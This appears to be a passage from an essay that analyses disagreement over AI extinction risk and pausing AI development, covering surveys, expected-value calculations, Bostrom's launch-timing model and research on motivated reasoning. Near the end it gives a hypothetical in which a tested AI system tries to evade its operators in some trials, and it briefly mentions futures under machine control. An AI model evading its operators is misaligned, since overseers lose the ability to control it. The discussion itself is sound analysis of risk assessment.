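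His survey also shows how a question can combine facts and values. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a person can think that others exaggerate a danger and still find it serious enough to worry about. Someone who agrees that researchers "should be concerned" might think a catastrophe is likely, or might think it is unlikely but would be terrible, and the answer doesn't show which. None of the survey's nine statements was about how bad extinction would be.

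### Asking how bad extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. People who chose the last two counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

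The largest experiment divided participants into five groups. One group read only the basic descriptions, and the others read altered versions.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Basic | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity will have a very good future unless it goes extinct | 77% |

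Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, but that doesn't show that three-quarters of the public share Victor's values. The reminder told people that survivors might recover and that humanity could have a long future if it didn't go extinct. Participants could have worked this out for themselves, yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad was more than twice as high among those who got the reminder as in the basic group. Many people in the basic group were probably thinking about the deaths, as Schubert, Caviola and Faber suggest, and had not considered the future.

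The zebra and infertility results support this explanation. People tend to think of zebras as a species, but in a human catastrophe they think of the individual victims. In the infertility version nobody dies, so there are no deaths to distract people from the missing generations. This version still differs from asking about freely chosen childlessness, because it makes people infertile against their will, and someone might object to that alone.

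The good-future version changed the facts by telling participants that people would be much happier than they are today, with no more wars or crime. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of people would reject the idea that extinction is uniquely bad after the simple reminder but accept it after being told the future would be wonderful. They seem to care about future lives but doubt that those lives will be good, which is an empirical disagreement with the supporter. Participants may also have guessed what answer the researchers wanted, since describing a wonderful future suggests that losing it would matter a lot.

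Even with that description, 23% did not find extinction uniquely bad, and Victor would be among them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber also questioned a small group recruited through networks of people who worry about existential risk, and most of that group found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. So the supporter and her colleagues may overestimate how many people already share their values. If she mentions humanity's long future in a conversation, she may not learn what the other person thought beforehand.

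In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, a later series of studies, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China about both the probability of human extinction and the priority of preventing it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. People wanted much more spent on prevention but ranked it as one important issue among several, and the researchers' arguments for giving it more priority had little effect.

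On the total view, a 5% chance would be more than enough if anything useful could be done about it. That suggests most respondents weren't adding up future lives. But they may also have doubted that spending more would help, or found it hard to compare small chances of enormous losses. A threshold of 30% combines all of these, and we would need further questions to separate them.

### A set of questions

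It is best if both people write down their answers before discussing them. Otherwise the second person may start from the first person's number and adjust it, or give a low probability because a high one sounds like support for a policy.

1. **"What is the chance that AI will have killed every human being by 2100?"** This reveals a forecast, as long as the person gives a number. "Very unlikely" isn't enough, since the skeptics' first estimates ranged from 3% down to one in a billion. The answer won't show what the person expects to happen to human control of the future, which needs its own question, or whether they would support a pause.

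2. **"What would that chance be if governments imposed a ten-year pause?"** This checks whether the person thinks the policy would work. Somebody who answers 10% to both questions may be very frightened of AI and still see no point in pausing. The answer doesn't show what they would be willing to give up if a pause did work.

3. **"What could you learn by 2030 that would change either number?"** This tells the other person which evidence is worth discussing. But people are not very good at predicting how they will change their minds. Concerned participants in the 2023 project often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, and then some of them became less worried because policymakers were paying attention.

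4. **"Suppose it has happened. Apart from the deaths and suffering, has anything been lost?"** Fiona has to be able to answer this without first agreeing that it will happen, so the question begins with "suppose". It shows whether a person believes in a further loss, but not how large they think it is or what it consists of. Some people will never have thought about it, and as the experiments show, a sentence or two of explanation can change their answers. It is worth asking again later.

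5. **"You can prevent only one of two disasters. The first is certain to kill a billion people. The second has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and will otherwise do no harm. Which would you prevent?"** With eight billion people alive, the second disaster would kill 800 million people on average. Victor, who is counting only deaths, should therefore prevent the first. The supporter should prevent the second.

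The fifth question makes people rank the outcomes, which is harder than calling both terrible. It also fixes the probabilities, as Hammond and Adelman did when they asked people to rate hypothetical bullets. Fiona's low forecast for AI therefore can't affect her answer, and she should choose the same disaster as the supporter.

Changing the one-in-ten chance gives a rough measure of how bad someone thinks the further loss is. Victor would switch to preventing the second disaster only if its chance rose above one in eight, because it would then kill more than a billion people on average. A supporter who thinks the further loss is 99 times as bad as the deaths would keep choosing to prevent the second disaster until its chance fell below one in 800.

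These numbers are less reliable because people have a limited ability to think about small probabilities. A person might also prevent the first disaster because they can't bear to let a billion people die for certain, even though they believe that extinction would be a much greater loss. One way to check for this is to make both disasters uncertain. The first could have a one-in-eight chance of killing seven billion people, after which the survivors fully recover, while the second stays as it was. The first would now kill 875 million people on average, still more than the second, so anyone who only counts deaths should still choose to prevent it. If the person now chooses to prevent the second, the certainty of the deaths probably influenced their earlier answer.

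## Calculate which difference drives the policy dispute

Two people who have answered these questions may differ about both the chance of extinction and how bad it would be. Perhaps only one of these differences explains why one person wants a pause and the other doesn't. They can find out by putting each person's answers into the same calculation, together with what a delay would achieve and what would be lost by it.

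Measured in expected lives, a delay is worth having if:

*reduction in the chance of extinction × loss from extinction > cost of the delay*

The first term is the change in the risk. A woman who expects a delay to lower the chance from 20% to 18% multiplies the loss by two percentage points rather than by 20%. She should also count extinction from every cause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a superintelligent system could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. A delay will tend to lower the total risk if AI is the greater danger, but it could raise the total if the other dangers are greater.

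### Two forecasts and two losses

In the 2023 forecasting project, the final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. We can treat these as forecasts of extinction and combine each with two counts of the loss, either the 8 billion people now alive or those 8 billion plus the trillion future people from the earlier invented case. Suppose that delaying AI by one year would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever its size.

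The estimate of lives lost to delay is based on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is the most lives a one-year delay could lose at today's death rate, because it assumes AI would have prevented every one of those deaths.

| Chance of extinction | Counting living people only | Counting a trillion future people too |
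|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 million lives: delay | About 20 billion lives: delay |
| 0.12% | 0.96 million lives: don't delay | 121 million lives: delay |

Each cell shows the expected number of lives that the delay would save or make possible. Only the bottom left figure is below 62 million.

Hugh, the man in that cell, argues with Joan, who is in the top right cell because she thinks the risk is 20% and counts everyone. Adopting either Joan's forecast or her values would be enough to make Hugh want the delay. He opposes it only because he combines a low forecast with a narrow view of who matters, so neither of them can say that their dispute over the delay is about facts alone or values alone.

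If Joan and Hugh try to calculate how much of their disagreement comes from their forecasts and how much from their values, the answer depends on which input they change first, because the two multiply each other. Joan expects the delay to save about 20 billion lives, and Hugh expects it to save about a million. If Joan switches to Hugh's forecast first, her figure falls to 121 million, and the forecast seems to account for more than 99% of the gap. If she switches to his values first, it falls to 160 million, and values seem to account for more than 99%.

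Joan has an advantage in the argument because she can win Hugh over by changing his mind about either the risk or the value of future people, whereas he has to change her mind about both. If she knows more about AI than about population ethics, she can argue about the risk alone.

The cause of a disagreement is easier to identify between people in neighbouring cells, because they differ on only one input. Hugh disagrees about the delay with the person in the top left because their forecasts differ, and with the person in the bottom right because their values differ. The people in the top left and bottom right disagree with each other about both inputs, but they may never notice because they both want the delay.

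### Break-even points

The break-even point is the reduction in risk at which the expected benefit equals the cost. If only living people count, it is 62 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points. If the trillion future people count too, the break-even point falls to about 0.006 percentage points, or one chance in 16,000.

Hugh thinks the whole risk is only 0.12%, so no delay could remove the 0.8 percentage points he would require. Even if a year's research made AI perfectly safe, it would save only 9.6 million expected lives on his figures. Joan therefore couldn't persuade him by arguing about how much safety researchers could get done in a year. The person in the bottom right shares Hugh's forecast but would want the delay if it removed about 5% of the risk, so it is worth discussing with her whether a year's research could do that. For Joan, removing 0.03% of the risk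 would be enough.

The share of deaths that AI would have prevented is also uncertain. If it were only a quarter, both break-even points would be a quarter as large. Hugh would still oppose the delay unless he thought the share was below about one in 65.

In the first example, Fiona and Victor each had an expected loss equivalent to 800 million deaths. By either person's figures, a delay that removed a tenth of the risk would save the equivalent of 80 million lives, which is more than 62 million. Both should therefore want the delay, but both oppose a pause.

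So they must disagree about another number in the calculation. Fiona has said that a pause in one country would only move the research to another, so she probably doubts that a delay would remove a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a twentieth, she and Victor would each expect it to save 40 million lives, and both would be right to oppose it. Victor might also think that 62 million is too low an estimate of the lives lost to a delay.

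### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

Bostrom's new paper asks what would be best for people who already exist, which is the question Victor cares about. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective. *Astronomical Waste* had argued that someone who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed, but the new paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

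He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, while we would not be safe even if we declined to develop superintelligence. He prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon may improve the odds, but the patient could die first.

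His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth minus the median age of people alive today. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

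(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high largely because of the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years. If it would raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%, with no change in values.

The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to enjoy its benefits. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance:

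*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is *r*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. The formula gives these waits:

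| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very slow, there may be little point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, the wait is short. The longest waits come at speeds in between, when the starting risk is high. According to this model, someone who thinks the risk is 50% but safety research is nearly useless should launch at once, while someone more hopeful about research should wait for years. So a person who opposes a delay may be worried about AI but pessimistic about safety research.

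### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes several assumptions. When the starting risk is 20% and research removes 10% of it a year, these changes move the result in different directions.

In the basic model, the best wait is eight months. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year further off it is, the best wait rises to about two years and eight months. The distant centuries of life that superintelligence could bring are worth much less to them, while the danger of dying soon matters nearly as much as before. The same discount rate lowers the 97% threshold in the simplest model to about 44%.

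If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero, because waiting would delay a much better life. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, waiting would still be worthwhile if the starting risk were above about 34%, because people killed by the launch would not benefit from it.

Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. The models so far treat living 1,400 years as 35 times as good as living 40, but few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore lets each extra year add less value than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. In the 20% case, this raises the best wait from zero to about a year.

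Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. But his middle setting, which produces the one-year wait, still assumes a fairly high tolerance for risk. A person with 40 years left who valued life this way would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 103 years. Many people would refuse, and they have reason to wait longer than the times in Bostrom's main tables.

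He also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. This tends to shorten the wait, because the old and sick can't wait long and the poor have less to lose.

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down after they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before putting it into general use. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to launch sooner when it passes and wait longer when it fails.

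### Labelling the inputs

Bostrom's inputs can be labelled in the same way as the premises of the argument for slowing AI.

| Input | Type |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | Evaluative |
| They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence | Empirical |
| They would have 1,400 years left if the launch went well | Empirical |
| The risk of launching today | Empirical |
| How fast research would reduce that risk | Empirical |
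| How much less a later year of life matters | Evaluative |
| How much better life would be afterwards | Both |
| How far to avoid gambling with life | Evaluative |
| Whether the badly off get extra weight | Evaluative |
| Whether a pause would backfire | Empirical |

The quality of life afterwards has both labels because people could agree on what life would be like and still disagree about how good it would be. Health economists can measure people's risk aversion when years of life are at stake, but whether a policy for everyone should reflect it is a question of value.

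The formula leaves out the last input. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, better chips might accumulate and allow a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For these and other reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

One empirical input, the death rate, is doubtful. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies every year. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. The lower number is compatible with an average of 40 years because most people alive are fairly young and won't die for decades. Today's death rate is the right one for a delay of a year or two, so the model overstates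 how many people would die during a short delay.

If research removes 10% of the risk a year, Bostrom's death rate implies that we should launch at once whenever the risk is below about 19%, while today's death rate lowers that threshold to about 6%. Victor thinks the risk is 10%, so he should oppose any delay if he uses Bostrom's figure, but want at least a short delay if he uses today's. Looking up the current death rate could therefore change his position on delay, even if his views about AI and future generations stay the same.

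The death rate also affects whether Hugh or Joan can more easily persuade the other, even if their beliefs and values stay the same. If a year's delay led to 200 million deaths, the top left and bottom right cells would switch to opposing it, and only Joan would want it. Hugh could then win her over by changing either of her inputs, while she would have to change both of his.

### Changing only who counts

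We can test how much Bostrom's choice of perspective matters by keeping the facts fixed and changing whom we count. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. A GreaterWrong commenter on the paper found that, in the basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years. The risk would fall to that level after about nine years. Launching at once would give a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 40 years would give about 507, because many people now alive would have died by then. But after 40 years the risk would be only about 6%.

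Someone who would give up a tenth of those 774 years for the sake of later generations could wait about 22 years and halve the risk at launch. Someone who gave the trillion future people full weight would wait nearly 120 years, if each year of delay led to 62 million deaths and nothing else threatened humanity.

If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence eliminated them, the best wait would fall to a little over 60 years. Binder (2021) studied this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even greater risk.

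In this example, the choice of whom to count changes the best wait from nine years to more than a century. It wouldn't have this effect if research couldn't make AI any safer, because then even someone who counted everyone would have no reason to wait.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's focus on people alive today. Bostrom says his paper only calculates what follows from a person-affecting perspective. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability clause and accuses him of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If anyone complains that the paper recommends something reckless, Bostrom can answer that it doesn't make recommendations.

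In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom clearly warns that deciding which timeline would be best, all things considered, requires weighing other important factors. But in the paper's conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that it is appropriate only if we leave out future generations. Readers who forget that condition will think he has shown more than he has.

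Other critics complained that the value assumption decides the result in advance. They argued that if the only question is how long people now alive will live, and only AI can let them live for centuries, then of course we should gamble on AI. One thought a persuasive paper would have put this assumption up front. Bostrom asked, "More up front than in the title?", referring to the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The critic replied that existing people care about the future of humanity, so readers can't tell from the subtitle that Bostrom has left this concern out.

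The critic is right about the subtitle but exaggerates how much depends on the assumption that only the living count. With the same values, changing the starting risk and the speed of research can lead to anything from an immediate launch to a wait of more than ten years. If successful AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, even someone who counted only the living would refuse a 50% risk. The assumption does rule out waits as long as someone who counts everyone might want.

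Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom expects people's concern for one another to roughly cancel out, since an old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might want an earlier one for hers. This doesn't answer Häggström, who also cares about generations not yet born. Many people alive today want successors (Scheffler thinks most do), and a theory that counts only living people can still count that desire. If Victor cares about getting people what they want, he has a reason to add it to Bostrom's calculation.

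Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom has said that we can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a patient can study the odds before deciding about surgery.

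That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it also shows that the calculation alone would not justify a launch. A surgeon who has worked out that an operation would extend a patient's life still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, someone could accept all of Bostrom's figures and oppose a launch because nobody had asked the public. This would be a disagreement about values, but not about how bad extinction is, so Joan and Hugh could disagree about consent even if they agreed on both inputs in the grid.

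Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also mean the expected share of people who die at launch. In the online discussion, the commenter imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), just as it would with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought that most people would find this deal horrible. But anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, while the surviving 3% could have descendants.

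Bostrom answered that he had meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that killing people at random might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, and a lottery in which a few live for centuries and the rest die at once is extremely unequal, even if everyone has the same chance of winning.

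These distinctions are fair, and they are all evaluative. But the distinction between killing and letting technology advance doesn't help a developer much, because a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone would be doing more than standing by. The commenter's case is also a useful test for Victor, who should ask himself which of the two deals is worse. If he thinks the gamble is worse because it would probably leave no survivors, he places some value on humanity's continuing, whatever he has said about the year 3000. If he instead rejects both deals equally because nobody may sacrifice most people to benefit a few, he objects to adding up years of life across different people, which both Bostrom's model and the grid do.

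Some readers pointed out that the model has only two outcomes, a very long life or a quick death. It leaves out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, or of whoever owns the machines, and might wish they had died. To include such a future in their calculation, the people in the grid would have to judge how likely it is and how bad it would be.

### Very small chances

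The person in the bottom right cell wants the delay although she thinks it would lower the chance of extinction by only 0.012 percentage points, or about one chance in 8,300. Some people refuse to reason this way when the chance is very small and the loss is enormous. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That is true only if extinction would mean the loss of at least ten thousand trillion lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

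If the woman in the bottom right decided to ignore any chance below one in a thousand, she would oppose the delay without changing her forecast or her view of future people. She and Joan would then disagree about what people ought to do when they know the probabilities. That is also a value disagreement, and learning more about AI could not settle it.

Her rule has problems. She thinks the chance of extinction is 0.12%, slightly more than one in a thousand, so she has to take the danger seriously but ignore a policy that would remove a tenth of it. She would also have to explain what to do about many small risks at once, because a government that ignored a thousand separate dangers, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone, would be ignoring a total risk of nearly 10%. But someone who never ignores a small chance can end up giving everything they have to a stranger who promises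 a large enough reward.

This objection is easy to confuse with a doubt about the evidence. She might ignore the one chance in 8,300 because she doesn't believe anybody can estimate the effect of a delay so precisely, and better evidence could remove that doubt. Joan can tell the two objections apart by describing to her a lottery with 8,300 tickets, one of which would save humanity, and asking her how much she would pay for a ticket.

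## Check whether values and probabilities have distorted each other

The calculation treats a person's forecast and values as separate inputs. Joan hopes to change either Hugh's low forecast or his view that only living people count, without changing the other. But perhaps Hugh's forecast is low partly because he hates the idea of governments stopping research. If so, evidence about AI will change his forecast less than she expects.

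A forecast can also influence a person's values. A man who has become certain that AI will kill everyone might find this easier to bear if he decides that humanity wasn't worth saving.

### Adjusting the facts to fit the verdict

In May 2015, Nebraska's legislature overrode its governor's veto and abolished the death penalty. Neither side admitted that its policy had a drawback. Supporters of abolition said that executions were immoral and also failed to deter crime, while the governor said that they were consistent with Catholic teaching and also good for public safety.

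Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, use this dispute to illustrate how people who think an act is wrong in itself tend to believe that it also has bad results, which spares them a choice between principle and consequences. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested this in a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. Respondents judged how wrong each practice was regardless of its effects, and then judged its effects. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a practice was, the more harm and the less benefit they expected from it.

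The survey doesn't show which belief came first. Some people may have decided that executions are wrong because they don't deter murder, and then failed to set this aside when asked to. So Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment in which participants gave their views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay for or against it. The essays contained only moral arguments and didn't mention deterrence or wrongful convictions. Participants who read the essay against capital punishment came to see executions as more immoral, and also as less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. The other essay had the opposite effects.

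This is good evidence that a moral argument can change a factual belief, at least while someone is completing a questionnaire. In a dispute about AI, someone who thinks it wrong in itself to build a rival to humanity might overestimate the chance that the rival will kill us, and someone who thinks it wrong for a state to forbid research might overestimate how many deaths a pause would cause.

In *Motivated political reasoning* (2021), Barron, Becker and Huck looked for the same effect without trying to change anyone's values. They ran an experiment with 1,500 Americans on six topics, including migration and eating meat. One group only judged how likely it was that factual statements such as "Animals feel less pain than humans" were true. Another group first said how far they agreed with related moral statements such as "It is wrong to eat animals".

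On average, the two groups gave almost identical answers about the facts. But when the researchers separated participants by political leaning, as planned, they found that people who had just stated their values moved towards the usual factual beliefs of their own political side. Left and right moved in opposite directions, so the shifts largely cancelled out in the average. The shift was nearly as large as the gap between left and right in the group that hadn't stated its values. This is a reason to ask for someone's forecast before asking how bad extinction would be.

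People don't always regard this influence as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence didn't support. A supporter of a pause may feel it would be irresponsible to give a low probability, and Fiona may feel that despair is a vice. Accusing either of bias probably won't help, and it might be better to ask what probability they would write down if nobody else would ever see it.

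### Liking a technology

A technology can be both very risky and very beneficial, yet people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is safe. Melissa Finucane and her co-authors attributed this to a mental shortcut they called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from their overall feeling about the technology.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, first asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had only about five seconds per rating, which left little time to go on anything but feeling. The negative correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was only slightly stronger for the hurried students (−0.80) than for the others (−0.75), where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and the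 sample was small.

Their second experiment is more informative. Students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, then read short texts about one or the other. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

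Many individuals didn't follow the pattern. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and mostly confirmed its results (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022).

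| What the text claimed | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The last result contradicts the theory, which predicts that judged risk will rise when people learn that a technology isn't very useful. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. People might instead be reasoning, perhaps badly, from one fact to the other.

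Whatever the cause, the effect could reverse someone's position on a delay. Suppose a woman who counts only living people thinks AI has a 7% chance of causing human extinction. She expects a one-year delay to remove a tenth of that risk, which would save 56 million lives on average, but also to cause 45 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. She therefore supports the delay. Then she reads an article about a promising AI-designed drug and raises her estimate of those deaths to 50 million, which is reasonable and doesn't change her conclusion. But the article also makes her feel warmer towards AI, and she lowers her estimate of the risk to 6% although she has learned nothing about whether people can control AI. She now expects the delay to save only 48 million lives, so she opposes it.

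### Fitting beliefs to one's group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied a similar effect in groups, called cultural cognition, which the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes as people's tendency to fit their assessments of risk and related facts to their group's values. In a study of 1,540 American adults, which Kahan and his colleagues published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change, though not more worried about it on average. Those with more scientific knowledge tended to be more worried if they favoured equality and collective action, and less worried if they favoured hierarchy and individualism.

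Kahan and three co-authors then gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users improved, but only because there were more users. The improvement rate was 75% with the cream and 84% without it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice this.

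Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. The most numerate were about 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For the least numerate, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to avoid conclusions they dislike.

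A 2023 study casts doubt on that conclusion. The psychologists Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. So we shouldn't assume that cleverer people are more biased, though we have no good reason to think they are less biased either.

People who feel well informed may be more likely to let their values distort their view of the facts. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports Liu and Ditto's finding that people with strong moral convictions and a high opinion of their own knowledge were more likely to cite "facts" in support of their moral positions. Many people who argue about AI in public have both traits.

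### What researchers have measured about AI

These experiments concern executions, nuclear power and guns, and people have had decades to learn what their side thinks about those issues. The results may not carry over to forecasts of extinction from AI.

The recent studies of AI risk don't fill this gap. Koçak and colleagues traced few of the podcast disputes about existential risk to values, but they say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. If a guest predicted that AI will be easy to control because he wanted that to be true, the models would still have labelled his premise a forecast. Koçak and colleagues also found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premise types once the topic was held constant. This counts against the idea that one side argues from facts and the other from morals, but it doesn't show whether either side's factual claims are unbiased.

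Field's survey of experts and the Forecasting Research Institute's check on its old forecasts, both from 2025, recorded what people believed without trying to change their values. A version of Liu and Ditto's experiment would be more informative. Half the participants would read an essay arguing, on moral grounds alone, that humanity ought to continue. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If the essay's readers gave higher estimates than the other participants, values would be affecting forecasts.

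Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity and value. If that happens, Kahan's findings about guns and the climate may apply to AI better than they do now.

### How sure is sure enough?

Values can also enter an estimate without bias. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements in their work. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

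Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For example, a scientist who doesn't know whether a batch of polio vaccine is meant for children or for animals can still say how likely it is to be safe, even though she can't say how much certainty is enough.

By Jeffrey's standard, a scientist can properly report that the risk is 2% but not that it is serious. "Serious" usually means high enough to call for action, which depends on what is at stake and what action would achieve. Suppose a one-year delay would remove a tenth of a 2% risk, or 0.2 percentage points. Someone who counts only people now alive would put the benefit at 16 million lives on average, fewer than the 62 million people who might die because of the delay. Someone who also counts a trillion future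 people would put it at about 2 billion lives. These two people could agree that the risk is 2% and disagree about whether it is serious.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the further hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey answered that being 2% confident of something is a state of mind, which doesn't require accepting any further hypothesis. That seems right about a forecaster's own confidence, but before an estimate is published, somebody has to decide that the work behind it is good enough.

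The philosopher Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides as cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while classifying them as healthy makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

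A researcher who tests an AI system faces the same problem. Suppose the system clearly tries to evade its operators in 10 of 1,000 trials, and another 30 trials are ambiguous. The evasion rate is 1% if she counts the ambiguous trials as harmless and 4% if she counts them as evasion. She can partly satisfy Jeffrey by publishing both figures, but she can't publish alternative figures for every choice she has made, including which tests to run.

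Differences of a factor of four compound when forecasters multiply numbers together. If two forecasters each multiply four such numbers, and one resolves every doubt toward a higher estimate while the other resolves every doubt toward a lower one, the first estimate will be 256 times as high as the second. For comparison, the forecasters in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 150.

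Douglas argues that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence to demand, but may not replace evidence. Fiona can insist on extra tests before she calls a system dangerous, because a false alarm would delay useful medicines. But she can't classify an ambiguous trial as harmless just because she would like AI to be safe.

### Facts hidden in values

A statement that sounds purely about values can also depend on a forecast. Barron and colleagues note that even a perfectly rational person's values may depend on beliefs. For example, someone might want people to stop eating animals because she believes animals feel pain much as we do. A discovery about animals could change her mind.

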